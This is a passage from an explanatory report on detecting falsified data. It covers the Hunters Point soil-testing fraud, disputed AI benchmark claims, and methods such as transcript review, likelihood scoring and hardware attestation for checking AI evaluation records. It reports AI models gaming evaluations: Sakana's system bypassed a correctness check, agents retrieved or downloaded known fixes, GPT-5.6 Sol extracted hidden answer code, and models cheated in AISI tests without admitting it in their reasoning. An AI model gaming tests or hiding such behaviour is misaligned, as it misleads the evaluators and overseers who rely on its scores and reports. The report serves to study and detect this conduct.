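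The company was right that a review that uses worst-case assumptions can't show how much of its data was false, and its competitors' interest in the outcome was a fair concern. But the lack of a confession about Parcel G is weak evidence that the work there was honest, and the actions of two rogue employees don't readily explain so many kinds of problems across so many units.

New samples could show whether some of the flags were right. After the 2012 discovery, workers resampled the places with anomalous results. At one former building site, the new readings were substantially higher than the reported ones, and new digging at five locations found contamination above the limits. This confirmed some of the flags, but the resampling covered the most suspicious samples, so it can't show how accurate the later reviews were.

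The wider retesting has been slow. Greenaction (2025), an environmental group that sued the Navy, says the agreed plan was to retest a third of the contractor's soil work first, and more if contamination turned up. Workers found a radioactive object in Parcel B, and the Navy's *Final Summary Report Radiological Object Recovery Parcel B* (2024) says the Navy will now dig up and test all the remaining trench soil. Courthouse News reports that a judge who ruled for the Navy in Greenaction's case still criticised it for making so little progress in eight years.

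The retests in Parcel G led to a new dispute. *CBG Statement on the Navys Airborne Plutonium 239 at Hunters Point* (2026), from the campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap, says the retests found too much strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, and accuses the Navy of changing its method until the excess disappeared. If the group is right, the Navy was testing into compliance. The Navy also found plutonium in one of more than 200 air samples, and U.S. Navy (2025) says a retest of that sample found none. One false positive in that many samples is plausible, but a laboratory that rechecks only its unwelcome results will miss any false negatives.

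Even a complete set of retests wouldn't give the error rate of either review, because soil can be clean when someone faked the original test. Dookhan's guesses, similarly, were often correct.

Tetra Tech EC agreed to pay $57 million to settle the fraud claims and $40 million for the government's cleanup claims. A federal judge refused to approve the $57 million deal in November 2025, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Tetra Tech EC, Inc*, but approved it in August 2026. Nearly $12 million of that settlement goes to the whistleblowers. Because the case settled, no trial tested the two reviews.

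### Screen everything, or wait for suspicion?

Some experts want to screen all data routinely and investigate whatever looks odd. De Viron and colleagues take this view of clinical trials, and Carlisle defends his method as a first screening step. Others would use statistics only when there is another reason for suspicion. Hartgerink and colleagues oppose automatic screening of the literature, and Crone suggests using unusually large effects as evidence in an investigation already under way.

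Waiting for a complaint before testing a submission leads to fewer false accusations. Suppose 30% of the submissions that whistleblowers complain about are bad. The test whose flags were right 25% of the time in the earlier example would then be right 87% of the time. But this approach misses every bad submission that nobody complains about, as *Anaesthesia* probably did before it routinely asked for spreadsheets.

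Routine screening might also deter misconduct. In the Dutch survey, researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct were less likely to report committing it, but this correlation doesn't show that fear of detection was the cause.

Routine screening seems better overall, as long as a flag leads only to a question, because the harm from a false positive depends mostly on what the checker does next.

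### A graded response

In the stroke trial, suspicion led to a statistical assessment in June 1992, an audit of the centre in January 1993 and an analysis of blood samples in June 1993. The drug levels didn't match the prescribed doses, and further tests showed that the centre's samples were mixtures of blood from a few people. Each step required more resources than the last but provided evidence that was harder to explain away.

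A regulator could treat its 65 flags in the same way. Suppose a private query clears 60% of the honest submissions, for example by uncovering a typing error. Raw data then clear 80% of those that remain, and an inspection clears 90% of the rest. At each step, 10% of the bad submissions also get through. (All these rates are invented.)

| After this step | Bad submissions left | Honest submissions left | Share that are bad |
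|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical screen | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Private query | 14 | 20 | 42% |
| Raw data | 13 | 4 | 77% |
| Inspection | 12 | 0.4 | 97% |

The regulator inspects 17 laboratories instead of 65, and can repeat the test, its most expensive check, for just the last dozen. It should ask for the raw data soon after the query, or even with it, because a query also alerts a forger, who may then destroy or improve the evidence.

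How sure a checker needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose publicly accusing an honest laboratory is 20 times as harmful as failing to accuse a dishonest one. An accusation is justified only if the chance of guilt is above 20/21, or about 95%. A private query does much less damage. If querying an honest laboratory is only a twentieth as harmful as failing to query a dishonest one, a query is justified when the chance of guilt is above 1/21, or about 5%. A flag that is right 25% of the time therefore justifies a private query but not a public accusation.

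Wrong accusations can also hurt people who never handled the suspect data. At Hunters Point, reviewers had a list of names associated with alleged falsification, and a worker could be on it merely because someone had accused their crew. Names from the list appeared on 23 of the 43 Parcel G forms that the Navy had marked as needing no further action. EPA treated a listed name as one piece of evidence for resampling the soil, but warned that it didn't prove the person had falsified anything.

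## Outside checks of AI benchmark claims

AI developers publish test scores with most new models, and customers, rivals and hobbyists check some of these scores in public. Most of the scores come from **benchmarks**, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

A model that solves 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A developer could simply invent the 400, but a real result can also mislead:

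| Problem | How a genuine 80% could mislead |
|---|---|
| Different model version | The developer tested a stronger model than the one it released |
| Different test setup | The model had more time, better tools or more helpful prompts than its rivals |
| Leaked answers | The model saw the answers in training, or looked them up during the test |
| Best of many tries | The developer tested 20 versions and published the highest score |
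| Faulty scorer | The marking program accepted wrong answers |

Publishing the best of many tries is selective reporting, and works much like testing a drug into compliance.

Some of these effects are small. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a broad multiple-choice test, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step. The other models in the comparison did not have this prompt. Without it, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

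### Running the test again

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and called it the world's top open-source model. Outside testers couldn't reproduce his scores, and some people accused him of fraud. Five days after the launch he wrote, "I got ahead of myself", according to Davison in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

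Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation about a month later. He blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an external service and inflated some scores, including those on two maths tests, MATH and GSM8K. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets of results:

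| Benchmark | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval | 91% | 89.0% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.9% |

The bug is a plausible explanation for the maths scores. The other changes are small. The HumanEval score, for example, fell by about three problems out of 164.

A more serious suspicion was that the online version of Reflection 70B had secretly passed users' questions to Claude, a model made by Anthropic, because some of the answers users received seemed to refer to Claude. Chaudhary said he could reproduce some of this behaviour but denied using Claude. He released the model, its training data and the evaluation code so anyone could repeat the tests.

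Rerunning tests in this way can show how good the released model is, but not what was running online in September. One Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to imitate the odd answers. Records from Glaive's server might have helped, but Glaive controlled them. Shumer accepted that the model hadn't achieved the scores he first reported, according to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

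OpenAI's o3 also scored lower in an outside test than OpenAI had reported. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

One possible reason for the lower score is that the benchmark had grown. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's comparison of an older set of 180 problems with the 290 that Epoch used. But a score of 25% on the older set means 45 solved problems. If the larger set included all the old problems, a model that solved those 45 and none of the new ones would still have scored 15.5%.

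The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. These differences could explain the gap without anyone having lied about the December result, though customers could easily have expected the higher score from the product they bought.

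OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it hadn't communicated this clearly enough. The conflict of interest was a reason to worry about inflated scores, but it doesn't explain why Epoch would publish a score much lower than the one OpenAI reported.

Users found a fault in the scoring behind a speed claim by the Japanese startup Sakana AI. In February 2025, Sakana announced an AI system that wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and said these kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*.

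A user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited a flaw in Sakana's evaluation code to avoid the check for correct answers (Import AI, 2025). Without that check, a program could skip the calculation and run extremely fast. Sakana apologised, closed many of the loopholes and said it would revise its paper. Repeating the evaluation with Sakana's own code would have reproduced the false result, so someone had to read the code or time the kernels another way to find the error.

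### A different Maverick

On the website LMArena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, an "experimental" version ranked second on LMArena, with a score of 1417. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to the website Skila AI. Meta had disclosed in fine print that the LMArena version was "optimized for conversationality". Researchers noticed this when they read Meta's documentation, according to a report quoted in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* (2025).

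Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, according to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026). Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle said people had trouble replicating the results because of differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Those differences could explain why the same model performed unevenly on different services, but not the LMArena ranks, because Meta had submitted a different model to LMArena.

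Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is strong evidence that the choice was deliberate, though he was leaving after a falling-out with the company's leadership, and the votes for the experimental version were real.

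### Private tries on LMArena

Meta had also tested many other versions. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 LMArena comparisons between January and March 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private Meta models in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on LMArena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Developers could test these variants privately and publish only one score.

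Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, even if the models are identical. To demonstrate the noise, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, which led the study. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's operators, Arena, disputed most of the study:

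| Claim in the study | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add about 100 points | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive |
| Identical copies can get notably different scores | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise |
| An unstated policy favours a few large companies | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows. Cohere tested nine |
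| Fully open-source models get under 9% of the data | Open models of all kinds make up 40.9% |
| Training on LMArena data can improve performance by 112% | That result is from ArenaHard, a separate set of 500 questions with an AI judge |

LMArena is right about the simulation. The study reports the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. The study attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with downloadable weights, and the combined share is close to LMArena's figure.

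The reply about overlapping margins is weaker, because a developer who picks the best score is exploiting ordinary noise. With margins of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would score just over 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually remove this advantage, as LMArena argues. New votes wouldn't remove an advantage that came from real differences between the variants, but in that case the winner really is better at pleasing LMArena's voters.

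LMArena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with Maverick's second place. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently. That would expose selective reporting directly, as a drug laboratory's audit trail does when it records every injection. The study discloses that Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, but anyone with similar data could repeat the count of private models.

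### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how to report different setups honestly. According to Forlini, the model scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that ARC Prize created. Reporting only one score would mislead some readers, because the higher one shows what the model can do with suitable tools, while the lower one is fairer for comparing it with models that used the standard setup.

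The setup affects scores on other benchmarks too. *Benchmarks as Software* tested agents, which are AI models that can use tools and run commands, on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. Switching one OpenAI model to a different setup cut its score by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap. The study found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, so a faulty benchmark can also make models look worse than they are.

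Scores can change after a developer publishes them. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and then went back to 4.2%. The reported score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a set of FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

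OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that a few points of noise were normal. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. But two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how much noise to expect.

### Recorded answers and a fake delay

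In March 2026, an agent called OB-1, from the company OpenBlock, ranked first on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The developer of a competing agent unpacked an archived copy of OB-1's software and found recordings of successful runs for 48 tasks, more than half the benchmark. The software directed the model to read the relevant recording before starting a task (Monk Z, 2026, *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*).

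Copying an answer is much faster than working one out, so the software also added a delay that made each run last a random 0.8 to 1.5 times as long as the recorded one. Someone checking for impossible workloads would have seen nothing odd in the timings.

Terminal-Bench's organisers confirmed that OB-1 contained encrypted solutions and removed it from the leaderboard, according to their *Leaderboard integrity update*. OpenBlock apologised publicly. An earlier OB-1 entry had used altered time limits, and the company said it hadn't known this was against the rules.

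The organisers now require a transcript of every successful run and use an AI model to check the transcripts for cheating. They also gave zero marks to several runs in which another agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions from the internet.

### Reading transcripts

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed. The fix is often on the web, and sometimes in the project's history files on the test computer, so an agent can find and copy it during the test. Reviewers can see this copying in the transcript's commands but not in the final score.

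The coding company Cursor used an AI model to review 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of this kind. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the history files, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup |
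|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The 63% figure overstates the inflation. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus's 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 under the restrictions. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fixes, just as many of the tests Annie Dookhan skipped would have given the result she reported. The restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate research. Cursor sells a competing product, but its own model's score fell the most.

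The size of the effect depends on the setup as well as the model. Jain found a gap of less than 1 point on SWE-bench Pro for the older Opus 4.6. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the same model's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% when only the history files were removed. Jain notes that the prompts affect how often agents look for the answer.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating mattered more than anything else in the result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would take, that it can complete half the time. METR found more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated three estimates:

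| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. A reader who saw only the passes and failures, without the transcripts, might have accepted the highest one.

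The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. These were attempts, and AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand so that successful cheating doesn't inflate its published scores.

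CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, found much lower rates in late 2025. Successful solutions that relied on cheating made up at least 0.3% of its transcripts on one cybersecurity benchmark and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures can't be compared directly with Cursor's 63%, which is a share of successful runs by a newer model on a different benchmark.

Reading the transcript of what a model did is a better check for cheating than asking the model. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The AI reviewers that search transcripts also make mistakes. AISI adjusted its reviewer several times to reduce false positives and still describes its counts as lower bounds.

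Transcripts can't reveal every leaked answer either, because a model that learned the fix in training can write it without looking anything up. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. New or secret problems are a better defence against this kind of leak.

Some developers check their own benchmark results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses leaks in all four of the agent benchmarks it uses. The developers removed the leaked history files and sent the fixes to the benchmarks' organisers. They also searched their own transcripts for cheating and found no significant amount. Outsiders would need the same transcripts to confirm that finding.

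### Deceit and access

OB-1 is the clearest case of deceit here, because hiding a set of answers and adding a delay to disguise it has no plausible honest purpose. LeCun's admission suggests that Meta deliberately tried to get better scores for Maverick, but Meta had disclosed, inconspicuously, that the version was different. Nobody has proved that Reflection 70B's developers lied. The evidence points to an error in Sakana's case, and to a different model and possibly a different setup in o3's. LMArena's rules allowed private testing.

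An agent may look up an answer even though its developer neither wanted nor expected it to. That matters for assigning blame, but not for deciding whether the score is valid. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* argues that a measurement fails if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood.

The checks that exposed these problems needed very different kinds of access:

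| Check | Case | What the checker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Reflection 70B, o3 | The model and the test problems |
| Reading the scoring code | Sakana | The kernels and evaluation code |
| Comparing model versions | Maverick | Meta's documentation and the released model |
| Counting private versions | *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Thousands of comparisons from LMArena |
| Unpacking the agent | OB-1 | An archived copy of its software |
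| Reading transcripts | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | A full record of each run |

Cursor could make its own transcripts because Opus 4.8 was available to use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR extra access, including the model's raw reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

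## How far these methods could check AI evaluation records

Cursor could check published coding scores because it could run the models and the tasks itself. Dangerous-capability tests are harder to check. They measure, for example, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers keep most of the tasks and transcripts private, partly because publishing them could be dangerous. How much outsiders can check therefore depends mainly on which records the law makes developers hand over.

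### What developers must keep, submit and publish

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale ("systemic") harm. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the code must normally send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk and explain the tasks, the scoring and how the testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's online guide, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories also keep a documentation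 form, covering matters such as datasets and computing power, for at least ten years.

The Act's duties began in August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

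The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a checker much less information. Its main testing duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't require them to submit raw data or transcripts.

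The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same summary duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office that administers the act may consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more detailed records later.

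| | EU Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025; enforceable for new models since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Test results | All relevant results, sent to the AI Office | Published summaries | Published summaries |
| Transcripts | At least five random samples per evaluation, more on request | Not required | Not required |
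| Maximum penalty for false information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A wrong number is therefore not enough to show a violation.

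### Checking the scores

The GRIM test needs only a percentage and the number of tasks. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 73.4% of 150 tasks. Solving 110 gives 73.3% and solving 111 gives 74.0%, so one pass over the tasks can't produce 73.4%. A made-up percentage with one decimal place would fail this check about 85% of the time with 150 tasks and about half the time with 500. With 1,000 tasks or more, every such percentage is possible.

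A developer could also get 73.4% innocently. It may have averaged several passes over the 150 tasks. Two to five passes can't produce 73.4% either, but six can, if the model succeeds on 661 of 900 attempts. Or seven tasks may have crashed, and the developer may have left them out and reported 105 out of 143. The checker should ask how many attempts and tasks the developer counted. An EU report should include these numbers, but a Californian summary may not.

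Scores from repeated runs can also be suspiciously close together, like the standard deviations in Sanna's paper. Suppose five runs on the same 150 tasks solve 109, 110, 110, 110 and 111. The binomial formula, which assumes the model has the same chance of solving every task, gives a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.733 × 0.267), or 5.4 tasks. On that assumption, scores this close together would occur in about one of every 1,500 sets of five runs.

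But tasks differ in difficulty, and a model may solve some every time and others never. If *p* is the model's chance of solving a task, that task adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total, so a task it always or never solves adds nothing. Here is how often an honest developer would get five runs at least this similar:

| Model's chances on the 150 tasks | Standard deviation | Five runs this similar |
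|---|---|---|
| 73.3% on every task | 5.4 tasks | 1 in 1,500 |
| Always solves 100, never solves 30, 50% on the other 20 | 2.2 tasks | 1 in 50 |
| Always solves 108, never solves 38, 50% on the other 4 | 1 task | 1 in 4 |

For a given average score, the variance is greatest when every task has the same *p*. So if success on one task doesn't affect another, the binomial formula gives an upper bound on the spread. A checker who treats that bound as the expected spread may accuse honest developers, because their scores will vary less than the bound whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

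Real results can be far more stable than the formula suggests. Yadav (2026), in *MemStrata*, tested a memory system for chatbots, which answered 92.6% of one benchmark's questions correctly. If every question had the same 92.6% chance, two runs would disagree on about 14% of them. When Yadav repeated unchanged requests, only 1.5% to 2.3% of the marks changed. (The repeat used the same random seed, which removes some of the variation.)

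Runs that differ by more than the binomial formula predicts are easier to interpret. They suggest that something changed between runs, such as the test setup, or that a fault affected many tasks at once.

### Checking transcripts and individual tasks

A developer that needs two runs of 500 tasks could do one run and copy its transcripts to make the second. A checker can look for copied transcripts as regulators look for copied blood profiles. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so long transcripts seldom match by chance. If a model had a 90% chance of repeating each of 500 word choices, two honest transcripts of the same task would match about once in 10²³ pairs. At 99%, they would match about once in 150 pairs. Honest runs will often produce identical answers when the answers are short or predictable, or when the developer turns the randomness off.

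The EU's minimum of five samples is far too small for detecting duplicate transcripts. If each of 1,000 transcripts has one duplicate among the others, five random samples will include a matching pair only about 1% of the time. A sample of 100 would contain about five pairs. The AI Office should also choose the sample itself, because a developer could leave out the bad transcripts. Comparing the order of commands and mistakes, as well as the words, could help detect copies that a forger has asked an AI to reword.

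Models tend to fail the same tasks, so a checker can compare one model's results on individual tasks with those of other models. Suppose every older model solves the same 40 of the 150 tasks. A better model should solve nearly all of those 40. If someone invents a score of 110 by marking 40 tasks as failures at random, about 11 of the failures will fall among those 40 easy tasks. A careful forger would put the failures on the hard tasks, and genuine results can have odd gaps, so a mismatch is better treated as a reason to read the transcripts than as proof. The checker also needs other models' results on the same secret tasks, which may exist only at the developer or an outside evaluator.

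The clustering test that detected misreporting in Gujarat has less data to use in AI evaluation records. Developers define their own capability thresholds and release only a few leading models a year, so there may be very few scores near any one threshold. If ten scores close to a threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, all ten would fall below it about one time in 1,000.

Even a sharp drop at the threshold could have an innocent cause. A developer may hold back or retrain any model that exceeds the threshold, and California requires published results only for models that developers release. The high scores would then be missing because the models were never released. A checker would need the results for unreleased models to rule this out.

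Workload arithmetic is more promising. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it can write at most 100 tokens a second, a 200,000-token transcript takes at least 33 minutes, unless parts of the work ran at the same time. Without such overlap, a log that shows the run finishing in ten minutes must be wrong. A report of 1,500 such runs implies 300 million tokens, which would take over four hours on servers that can write a combined 20,000 tokens a second.

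Someone who invents a run can also invent plausible timings, as OB-1's fake delay showed. Records of computing use are harder to fake if they come from another company. But a large developer uses so much computing power that a few missing hours wouldn't show up in its total, so the checker needs records for the machines that ran the test.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes a stricter form of this accounting for detecting secret training. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun some of the jobs to check the register's accuracy. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted with the developer's secrets.

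### Logs and copies outside the company

A complete log of runs is the best evidence of selective reporting, as it was at Able Laboratories. But testers normally run an AI model many times, because they have to try different prompts and tools to find out what it can do, and because software often crashes. The developer should therefore write down in advance which runs will count and why it might exclude one. In a dangerous-capability test, the checker should look especially for high scores missing from the report, because a low score is the reassuring result.

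The developer usually controls this log, so a copy held elsewhere protects better against changes. A cloud provider may know when a test machine ran and how much computing it did, but it won't necessarily have the transcripts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, discusses proposals for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers. Monitoring individual requests raises serious privacy problems, and a developer with its own data centre has no outside provider to ask.

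Outside evaluators can keep transcripts of the tests they run. The EU code has signatories submit any available reports from these evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and lets evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had. The AI Office could then compare the evaluators' account with the developer's. As with the Moscow database, the copy needs to have been made before any changes to the records.

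### Running the model again

The volunteers' blood samples eventually run out, and nobody can measure the air over Beijing in 2008 again. But a developer can repeat a test of an AI model years later if it keeps the test setup and the model's **weights**, the numbers learned in training that the model's behaviour depends on. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission run its own evaluation of a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer has complied.

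Suppose the developer reported 110 of 150 tasks solved and a second party's rerun solves 96. Under the binomial formula, the gap is about 1.8 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. If only 20 tasks are uncertain, as in the second row of the table above, the same gap is 4.4 standard deviations. Stable task results therefore provide an innocent explanation for very similar runs, but they also make a failed rerun more informative. A failed rerun would still not show intent, because the developer might have tested an earlier version or used a different setup.

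A checker with the model's weights can also test whether the model wrote a particular transcript. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The checker feeds the recorded text back in and looks up the probability the model gave to each token in it, without needing the model to write the same text again.

Suppose a transcript has 100 places where the model chose between two words. The model the developer says it tested picks the first word 90% of the time, and a weaker model picks it 80% of the time. The transcript has the first word 90 times and the second 10 times. The likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.8)⁹⁰ × (0.1/0.2)¹⁰, or about 39 in favour of the claimed model. With 1,000 places in the same proportions, it would be almost 10¹⁶. A real model chooses among thousands of tokens, and its probabilities change at every step, but the calculation is the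 same. Few of the methods in the earlier cases could produce evidence this strong from one record.

This could reveal a swapped model, a passage someone rewrote by hand, or a hidden instruction to fail. If the developer removed that instruction from the transcript, the model's answers would look very unlikely given the instructions that remained.

The method can't detect selective reporting, because the model did write every transcript. It also can't directly authenticate text the model didn't write. In a hacking test, someone could change the test computer's reply from "access granted" to "access denied". The model's next words would probably look strange after the change, but if the reply was the last line, there would be no next words to check. The checker should therefore also rerun the commands.

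### Access, randomness and retired models

Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so few outsiders will get a copy. The developer could instead run the scoring under supervision or provide the token probabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories to the EU code must give outside evaluators adequate access, for example to the scores used to compute token probabilities and to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. But a signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe.

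Repeating a run exactly is harder than scoring its transcript. A checker would need the model's settings and the state of the random-number generator when the run began. Even that may not be enough, because computers round numbers as they calculate. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different answer from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. A tiny difference can change one token, and then everything the model writes after it. Failure to reproduce a transcript exactly is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a checker who scores transcripts has to allow for small differences in the probabilities.

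Developers also retire models, and the Californian and New York laws don't require them to keep the weights, so a rerun may be impossible by the time someone asks for one. Even if the model is still online, it may be running different weights under the same name. Yadav makes this point about GPT-5.5, which marked the answers in the memory tests. When an AI does the marking, the checker also needs that model and its instructions. On one benchmark, the same answers scored 78% when the marker was given only a reference answer and 91% when it was also given the original conversations.

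### Signed logs and hardware attestation

A developer can make a log harder to change by signing each entry and including a **hash**, or short digital fingerprint, of the previous one. Anyone who changes or deletes an old entry breaks the chain. But the developer holds the signing key, so it could rebuild the chain from that point. If it regularly deposits the latest hash with an outsider, the outsider can detect such changes without seeing the log's contents.

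But a signed log is still the developer's own account. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) points out that the signature shows which key signed the record, not which model was running. The proposed remedy is **hardware attestation**, in which a security chip vouches for the computer:

1. As the computer starts, the chip records hashes of the software it loads, ideally including the model.
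2. An outside verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the recorded hashes, the random number and a hash of the test result.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the software hashes with the approved ones.

In Sokolov's demonstration, the verifier accepted the genuine record and detected a changed model hash, a reused signature, and a forged result. The demonstration used a software-simulated security chip and a placeholder for the model's hash, so it shows that the steps work together but not that they would stop a determined developer.

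Some of the hardware already exists. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas on Nvidia's AI chips that could run only code both sides had approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. This could show that a developer tested the same weights it later released. In 2024 they thought existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

Ansari's 2026 survey reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of tools. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, 15 have a technical basis in commercial products. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A second person rated seven of the 20, agreed with Ansari on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

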